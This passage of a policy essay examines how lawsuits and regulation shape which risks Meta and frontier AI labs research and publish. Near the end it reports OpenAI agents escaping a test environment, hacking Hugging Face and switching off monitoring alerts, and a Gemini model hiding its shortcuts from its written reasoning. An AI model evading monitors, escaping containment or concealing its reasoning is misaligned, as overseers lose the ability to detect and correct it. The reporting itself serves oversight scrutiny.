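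The largest settlement came on August 26, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Associated Press, 2026; CBS News, *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*, 2026). Meta put the total at $18 billion, which apparently included a large award to Texas. The judge approved the agreement the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

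Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). It will pay about $5 billion more only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum between them. The guaranteed part comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' daily use, stop notifications during school hours and check ages more reliably. An independent auditor will assess whether the new features work. Meta presented the deal as building on its existing efforts to support teenagers. The settlement does not end the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

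The states' investigation followed the 2021 newspaper reports about Meta's internal findings, so the leak helped start a very expensive case. But the settlement's size can't be attributed to the research alone, because the states also accused Meta of illegally collecting data on children under 13, and the case ended before the jury could weigh the evidence.

### Did other platforms learn to study less?

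Other companies could conclude from Meta's experience that it is safer not to test for risks. In the earlier model, a leak raises the expected penalty for hiding a bad result, which can make avoiding the test a better choice than running it and keeping quiet.

The best-known support for the claim is Zuckerberg's 2021 email. He wrote that YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand", that Twitter and Snap might lack the resources for such research, and that leaks might be part of the reason other companies had chosen a different approach. But he wrote this one day after the first story, so he was describing what rivals already did. He was also defending his own company's record and had no inside knowledge of his rivals.

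Evidence from the other platforms is thin and mixed. Snap began publishing an annual index of young people's digital well-being in 2022, after the leak, but a company can publish a general survey and still avoid harder questions about its own product. The school districts accuse Snap of "willful blindness", but that accusation alone does not show that Haugen's leak changed what Snap studied. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony and with people from Google, told senators that lawyers' control over research was "pure Meta". The claim that exposure discouraged research across the industry is therefore unproven. Comparing the number of safety studies and researchers at YouTube, Snap and TikTok before and after September 2021 would be a much better test.

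The evidence that exposure changed research at Meta itself is stronger, and the main pressure seems to have shifted over time, starting with bad publicity. Zuckerberg's email followed a newspaper story and complained about the media, though he labelled it "privileged and confidential", which suggests he also had lawyers in mind.

By late 2022, legal action was a more immediate concern than new regulation. Courts had begun to combine the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, and one of the four documents in the Washington case refers to those lawsuits. Two others refer to government enforcers who were investigating Meta. They were applying existing law to what Meta had already done, and many state attorneys general later sued, so the investigations were closer to litigation than to the threat of a new rule. Congress was also considering the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms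 to take care to prevent harm to children. Meta lobbied against the bill, but the judge did not mention the bill when she described the lawyers' advice.

Regulation probably mattered more for research on headset users' ages. If Savage is right, knowing which users were under 13 would have obliged Meta to remove them, so the company had a reason to avoid that research even without leaks or lawsuits.

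## Which AI risks frontier labs investigate

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta is another. A chatbot could help someone make a weapon, make a lonely user dependent on it or reproduce a novelist's work without permission. Each lab decides how much research to do on such risks.

The earlier cases suggest that a company is most likely to study a hazard if a regulator may act without proof of harm and a reassuring result would keep the regulator from acting. It also has a reason to do research that helps fix the product. It is least likely to study a hazard when someone else must prove harm first and its own findings could supply the proof. Applying these conditions to AI requires knowing which risks the law covers.

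### The risks that AI laws cover

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text of the law, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deals with "catastrophic risk". This means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. An AI model must also have contributed to the incident in one of these ways:

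- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Many harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to injure themselves in 60 separate conversations, the injuries would not come from a single incident.

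SB 53 requires labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk and the results. The state can fine a lab up to $1 million for each violation. However, each lab writes its own framework, so skipping a test breaks the law if the lab promised to run it, but may not otherwise. This gives labs some reason to promise little, much as American chemical law gave companies a reason not to test.

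New York's RAISE Act covers almost the same risks as California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, after the legislature had brought it closer to the California law. New York will require labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and a state department will be able to write further rules.

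The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". They must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This definition does not clearly cover a chatbot that makes one user dependent on it.

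The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine labs up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A lab with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

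Other rules deal with more everyday harms. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that most American state laws and proposals on AI concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Another law firm, ZwillGen (2025), reports that some states have also considered rules for companion chatbots and AI in mental health treatment. The EU has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates. These dates come from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

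### What the earlier cases predict

Labs are likely to do a lot of research on whether their AI could help people make biological weapons. The main AI laws require large labs to address this risk before anyone has proved harm, as in case B of the earlier model, where the agency is ready to act on suspicion. A lab can also use the results to train its AI to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals lose it few customers.

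Cyberattacks should get similar attention, though they are harder to prevent without making the product worse. A model that can find software flaws can help attackers exploit them or help owners repair them, and many customers pay for help with repairs. Loss of control should also rank high, because a model that ignores instructions is both dangerous and a poor product.

Of the three sets of rules for frontier labs, only the EU code covers persuasion as a risk in itself. Persuasion is also hard to separate from explaining and writing well, which customers want. This suggests that labs do a moderate amount of research on persuasion risks.

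The threat of lawsuits probably leads labs to do less research on emotional dependence. People who sue over a chatbot usually have to show that it injured them, and the lab's own study could help them do so, as Meta's surveys of teenagers helped the school districts that sued it. Labs may also have a commercial reason to avoid this research, since people might use a chatbot less if it were designed to discourage dependence.

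Labs are also likely to study bias less than weapons. Courts and agencies usually need evidence of an unfair outcome, and the responsibility often falls on the employer or bank that used the model. Copyright owners, too, must show that a lab copied their work, and a study of which books a model can reproduce would help them do so. The lab could block the model from printing long passages, but it could not easily remove a book from a trained model.

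Job loss is different because no regulator can ban a model for replacing workers. Research would not fix the problem, since many customers pay for AI to save labour. Regulation therefore neither encourages nor discourages research on job loss, and a lab would need some other reason to do it.

Anyone making these predictions in late 2026 already knows roughly what the labs study, so a mismatch is more informative than a match, which supports the theory only weakly.

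### Risks in the labs' safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the risks that twelve companies' frameworks covered in December 2025. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons. Ten covered cyberattacks, or eleven counting Cohere, whose framework mentions malware. Eight covered loss of control or a related danger, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

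Far fewer frameworks covered other risks. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA included persuasion or manipulation, and only Cohere and NVIDIA included discrimination. METR lists no framework as covering emotional dependence, job loss or copyright. Most of the companies wrote their frameworks specifically for severe risks, so they may still have addressed those subjects elsewhere.

A framework can also mention a risk without committing the company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

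The researchers found that safeguards against loss of control were especially weak, and that companies typically described open research questions rather than measures they would take. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Such low scores would be expected if companies mainly studied the risks regulators already ask about, since finding a new risk could create new duties. But unknown risks are also harder to plan for, and the scores measure written commitments rather than research.

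### Research papers from companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five AI companies and six universities published from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help identify the 1,178 about safety or reliability, of which 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

For most of the analysis, the researchers divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety in general.

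The companies concentrated on work that a lab can do before releasing a model. Most of it was alignment (training models to behave as intended) or testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues found that this focus had grown, while the companies' attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, had declined. Only about 15–35% of the testing papers from companies and universities combined dealt in any depth with how models behave in real use.

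The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems. These words appeared in only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities', counting all such papers, not just those on safety. The gap between companies and universities varies from topic to topic. The last two columns below show each count as a share of the group's total output.

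| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Effects on behaviour | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
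| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Relative to their output, universities published almost three times as much on misinformation as companies did, while companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. Customers quickly notice wrong answers, so this supports the idea that companies study what helps them fix their products. The copyright figures give less support to the idea that companies avoid research for fear of lawsuits, because universities had hardly studied copyright either, even though they faced few of the roughly 30 copyright suits then pending against AI developers.

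Keyword matching makes these counts rough. A paper that mentioned finance counted under finance whether or not it was about risk, and only 18% of the finance papers concerned safety or reliability. "Spam" and "phishing" counted as misinformation, though they are closer to fraud. The behaviour category mixed persuasion with reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in that category on addiction or on forming relationships with AI, but the search could have missed a study that used other words, such as "companionship". The search had no terms for job loss.

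The sample also left out system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, which contain many of the labs' tests for dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not collect papers directly from Meta's website, and 92 papers had no abstract to search. A lab that studied a hazard privately would look the same as one that never studied it. The data end before California passed SB 53 and the EU finished its code, so they cannot show how either affected research.

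### Predictions and observations

The table sets the predictions beside the evidence. "Frameworks" are the twelve on METR's list, and the predictions are rough judgements, not calculations.

| Hazard | Who could regulate | Proof of harm needed first? | Does research help fix the product? | Predicted research | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | EU, California, New York from 2027 | No | Yes | High | In 11 frameworks |
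| Cyberattack | EU, California, New York from 2027 | No | Partly | High | In 10 frameworks |
| Loss of control | EU, California, New York from 2027 | No | Yes, in theory | High | In 8 frameworks, with weak safeguards; much alignment research |
| Persuasion | EU | No | Partly | Medium | In 2 frameworks; OpenAI stopped testing before release |
| Emotional dependence | Some states, courts | Usually | Yes, but people may use the product less | Low | In no framework; few papers |
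| Bias | Many states, courts, EU from December 2027 | Usually | Partly | Low to medium | In 2 frameworks; mostly university research |
| Job loss | Nobody directly | No rule applies | No | Low | In no framework, but Anthropic publishes regular reports |
| Copying of protected works | Courts | Yes | Partly | Low | In no framework; about two company papers |

The predictions are accurate for weapons, cyberattacks, and hazards that mostly lead to lawsuits, but they are least accurate for job loss. Anthropic launched its Economic Index reports in February 2025 and had published six by July 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Each report uses millions of conversations to show what kinds of work people do with Claude. The reports do not directly measure whether anyone lost a job, but they are more than a company would produce if it studied only what regulators might ask about.

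The earlier model can explain this after the fact. If no agency can restrict a product because of a bad result, the result does the company little harm. Anthropic could then publish the research for other reasons, such as influencing economic policy or attracting business customers. Exxon similarly hoped its climate research would make policymakers more willing to listen to it.

The number of laws about a risk is a poor guide to how much companies research it. For example, state legislators have given bias more attention than catastrophic risk, but companies' published research has moved away from bias. This may be because the laws mostly put the burden on employers, banks and other users of AI, rather than requiring the labs themselves to test for bias.

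### OpenAI drops persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks that its safety framework tracks. The first version of the framework, released in 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this list with biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

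Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". One of the company's criteria for tracking a risk was that the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo, which might not be true of a propaganda campaign.

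No American law required persuasion tests, so the weak threat of regulation may have made it easier for OpenAI to drop them. But the EU was already drafting the code that now requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and finished it three months after OpenAI dropped the tests. A lab preparing for the code would have had a reason to keep its tests, so the timing fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI chose its research mainly by anticipating regulation.

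Monitoring may also produce better evidence than a laboratory test about how people actually use a model for propaganda, but it detects a campaign only after it has begun. Without knowing how much OpenAI spent on testing and monitoring, one can't say whether the change reduced its research on persuasion or moved it to a later stage.

### What changed at Anthropic after the laws

Anthropic can be compared before and after the new rules. In August, Anthropic (2025) reported that its voluntary policy set thresholds for two dangers: AI that helps make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI that does AI research by itself. A model that crossed a threshold would need stronger safeguards.

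In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to comply with SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic kept the voluntary policy and revised it in February 2026. The policy's thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but still not cyberattacks or manipulation.

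Anthropic's inclusion of manipulation in a legal document is some of the best evidence that legal rules changed what a frontier lab formally commits to assess. SB 53 does not list manipulation as a separate risk, so the EU code is the more likely reason for including it. But the effect on research may have been small, because Anthropic was already studying cybersecurity and election integrity in August 2025 and may only have moved existing work into the document. Comparing the number of staff and tests devoted to manipulation before and after December 2025 would show whether the research grew.

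### How much computing power goes to safety

AI research needs a lot of expensive computing power, or compute, so the share a lab gives to safety would show its priorities better than a list of risks. Labs have published little about that share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, the whole pledge would equal only 2% of the company's total compute if the total later grew tenfold.

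Gan also cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes building stronger models, so it does not show how much went to safety. Gan's own calculations start from the assumption, not a measurement, that a lab gives 5% of its compute to safety research.

The EU code may eventually lead to better figures on safety research. It requires labs to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and compute, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A regulator checking compliance could ask how much compute those people received, but the answer would depend on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so a lab that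 had to meet a quota might relabel work it would have done anyway as safety research.

### Beliefs, tractability and competition

Labs may study catastrophic risks because their leaders believe the risks are real. Strauss and colleagues attribute the labs' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to ideas about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Many founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic worried about this before their companies had much to sell.

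Differences between companies support this explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included loss of control or AI that improves AI in their frameworks. Meta, whose chief AI scientist Yann LeCun publicly dismissed fears of AI takeover, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. All four companies faced much the same prospect of American regulation, so the threat of regulation does not easily explain the difference. But beliefs cannot explain everything, since Microsoft and Amazon also covered advanced autonomy or automated AI research, though neither company was founded on such worries. They may have been following the other labs or preparing for regulation.

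Some hazards are also easier to study than others. A lab can ask a model hundreds of questions about viruses in an afternoon and have biologists grade the answers. But learning whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it may require following users for months and comparing them with people who use it less. This difference helps explain why so much research happens before release. It does not explain, however, why labs devote so much effort to alignment, which is very hard, or why OpenAI dropped persuasion tests it already knew how to run.

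Competition explains the research on accuracy and some of the research on alignment, because both can make a product more attractive. It may also discourage a lab from studying emotional dependence if the remedy would send users to a rival. Competition poorly explains why labs test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since those tests bring in few customers. Companies may still want the tests to protect their reputations, since a single attack could damage the whole industry.

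### Labs' frameworks came before the laws

The law may also match the labs' research because lawmakers copied the labs. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. The EU finished its code in July 2025, and SB 53 became law two months later.

SB 53 states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as a best practice. Legislators made the practice compulsory because not all companies reported enough. The law also requires each lab to explain how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", so the labs' own practices can influence what they must later address under the law.

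The four risks on the EU's list are nearly the same as those in OpenAI's 2023 framework, with "harmful manipulation" in place of persuasion and "loss of control" in place of autonomy. The EU may have borrowed from OpenAI, or both may have listened to the same researchers. Either way, the predictions in the table are partly circular, because they are based on laws that the labs' earlier choices may have shaped.

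This does not rule out an effect from the threat of regulation, which comes before any rule exists. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a US Senate subcommittee to require licences for the most capable models. Governments were considering rules, so the first frameworks could have been defensive, but no private document like Henry Shaw's memo at Exxon has emerged to confirm it.

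Companies' beliefs and the ease of testing were most plausibly the main influences on the original list of risks, and lawmakers then adopted much of it. Since then, the laws have probably made the list harder to shorten and added to it slightly, as Anthropic's compliance framework suggests. Their effect would be clearer if they led sceptical companies to study risks they had previously left out. Comparing Meta's frameworks from before and after January 2026 would be a good way to check, because SB 53 covers loss of control and Meta's earlier framework did not.

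### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the labs emphasise catastrophe because it serves their interests. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In a discussion on the institute's website, she called Anthropic's concern for safety a "veneer". She argued that the company had focused on possible future disasters since its first safety policy and had paid too little attention to harm from current models, including ordinary chatbot errors.

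The broader charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. If legislators worry mainly about engineered plagues, they may have less time for bias, copyright or emotional dependence, which could cost the labs money to remedy now. Rules on catastrophe may also be cheap for established labs, which already do most of what the rules require, and expensive for new rivals. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a lab with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% at one with $100 million.

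Like the tobacco companies' diversionary research, this may shift public attention. But a lab that shows its model can help make a weapon has produced evidence against its own product, which diversionary research is meant to avoid.

SB 53 largely requires practices that the big labs had already adopted, as one would expect if they had shaped the law. But its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does little to keep out small rivals. The licences that Altman proposed in 2023 could have been a much greater obstacle, depending on which companies needed one.

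Talk of catastrophe also has not stopped legislators from dealing with current harms, since most state AI laws and proposals are about bias, discrimination and deception. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill on catastrophic risk, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's opposition does not disprove the charge, because a lab can want attention for a danger without wanting strict rules about it, but it does suggest that the labs did not see every rule on catastrophe as favourable.

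In the labs' defence, a disaster that kills thousands of people deserves research even if it is unlikely, because nobody can learn to prevent it by trial and error, as car makers learn from crashes. Anthropic also studies discrimination and the emotional effects of AI, not only weapons. Khlaaf could reply that listing a subject does not show how much work a lab does on it, and the published counts of papers are more consistent with her view. The counts show that labs neglect many current harms, but not that they do so to win favourable rules. Records of the changes each lab privately asked legislators to make to bills on both disasters and current harms would be better evidence of that motive.

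## Which AI findings frontier labs publish

After a lab investigates a risk, it has to decide whom to tell about the result. Publishing may help others avoid the danger, but it also gives regulators and people who sue the lab something to quote. In late 2026 one lab described this drawback to its investors, and lawyers began quoting labs' own warnings in court.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

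On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The company warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). It also warned that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Anthropic added that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

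The warning about litigation could apply to any admission, including a bad test result, but the warning about regulatory action is mostly about taking sides in political arguments. Anthropic's biggest dispute with the government started when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. The dispute did not start with a published study. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that one court called the government's actions retaliation, but an appeals panel later upheld the label.

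The prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic will publish less. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's list took up about 30% of the filing. The same law can require a company to disclose awkward facts. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline" as a result.

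However, a prospectus covers risks to the people buying the shares. Chakravorti, who keeps a public register of harms from AI, objects that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI only once and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of abilities that people leave to a machine. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti argues that these reports describe the company's efforts rather than the results.

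### Lawsuits that quote the labs

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a California court to stop them from developing or releasing new models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits argue that the companies have broken the state's Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The companies did not immediately comment.

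In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits quote the companies at length. They cite Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity, and an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus, dated two days before the lawsuit, in which the company doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic had warned about litigation less than three weeks before the lawsuit.

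Most of these quotations are broad forecasts rather than research results, so a lab could stop predicting disaster and still publish its tests. Saying little might not have kept a company out of the lawsuit. Meta's leaders have generally sounded less alarmed than their rivals, but the nonprofits sued Meta too, quoting a milder remark by Mark Zuckerberg about "safety concerns". The nonprofits also rely on cyberattacks that AI agents have already carried out, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' frankness added to their legal risk.

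Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew were dangerous.

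California is using some of OpenAI's own research against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta cited two of the company's recent publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. In the other, it found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

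The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

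No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if the two totals are right, the gap does not prove deception. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation, and publishing the details of others might have helped attackers. A list showing how serious each incident was would be much better evidence.

The possible fine depends on what counts as a violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI organisations. The total would be $250,000 if a court counted each of 50 undisclosed incidents as a violation, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

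The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of previously non-public security incidents. The agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.

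On the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives. An agency spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands are not findings of wrongdoing, but the agency can use the incident records and the marketing materials to compare what each company knew with what it told customers.

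Consumer protection law makes it risky for a lab to reassure the public while holding evidence of danger. The lab can reduce that risk by publishing the evidence or by promising less. Withholding the evidence is also risky. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced Florida's suit, which accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks from ChatGPT users and suppressing internal safety warnings. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

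### What labs reportedly hold back

In December 2025, WIRED cited four unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. At least two members of the economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", as eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports. He now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

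OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. This could be a reasonable view of a company's responsibilities, but it could also lead OpenAI to delay bad news until it has good news to announce with it.

OpenAI has continued to publish on the subject. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, the company wrote that it wanted to share data widely and to avoid overstating immediate disruption or understating the long-run impact. The report does not show whether OpenAI held back its least welcome results. A finished study that managers refused to release would be stronger evidence of that than the departures.

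The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind said the company did not block papers on security flaws. Competition explains most of this better than the threat of regulation does, since a six-month delay mainly keeps useful methods from rivals.

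David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to the trade site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The resignation is a reason for concern because Robinson was well placed to know what the reports left out, but the complaint about culture is not evidence that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding.

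### Unwelcome results that labs published

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
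- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Among 800 million weekly users, the first two figures come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are in crisis. A detector that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 800 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The estimated rate would be 0.18%, when the true rate is 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change considerably.

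OpenAI published the figures after a family sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. In September Bonta said he had discussed the case with Altman and was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The timing suggests that legal pressure encouraged OpenAI to publish, but the company also had an improvement to announce: it said an updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations.

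Some of the test scores may exaggerate that improvement. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated model behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. But *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that OpenAI built its new tests around cases that existing models handled badly. Suppose a model answers any difficult question well half the time, and a tester keeps only the questions it got wrong. The same model will get about half of those right on a second try without having improved. Clinicians also compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, and found 39–52% fewer undesired answers.

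The figures also do not show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress. To find out, OpenAI would need to run an experiment like Meta's halted one on quitting Facebook. People suing OpenAI can use the figures to show that it knew vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, but not to prove that ChatGPT injured them. Publishing the figures was therefore less risky than it might seem.

OpenAI's work counts against the prediction that the threat of lawsuits would limit research on emotional dependence. The company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Lawsuits may encourage research on a hazard that is already in the news, as with the morning-sickness drug Bendectin.

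In October 2026, Google published a different kind of bad news, a mistake in its own training, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally also applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

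Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This matters because safety staff read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Outsiders cannot see Google's training runs, so they would probably never have learned of the mistake on their own. But Google could present it as a lesson that supported its existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

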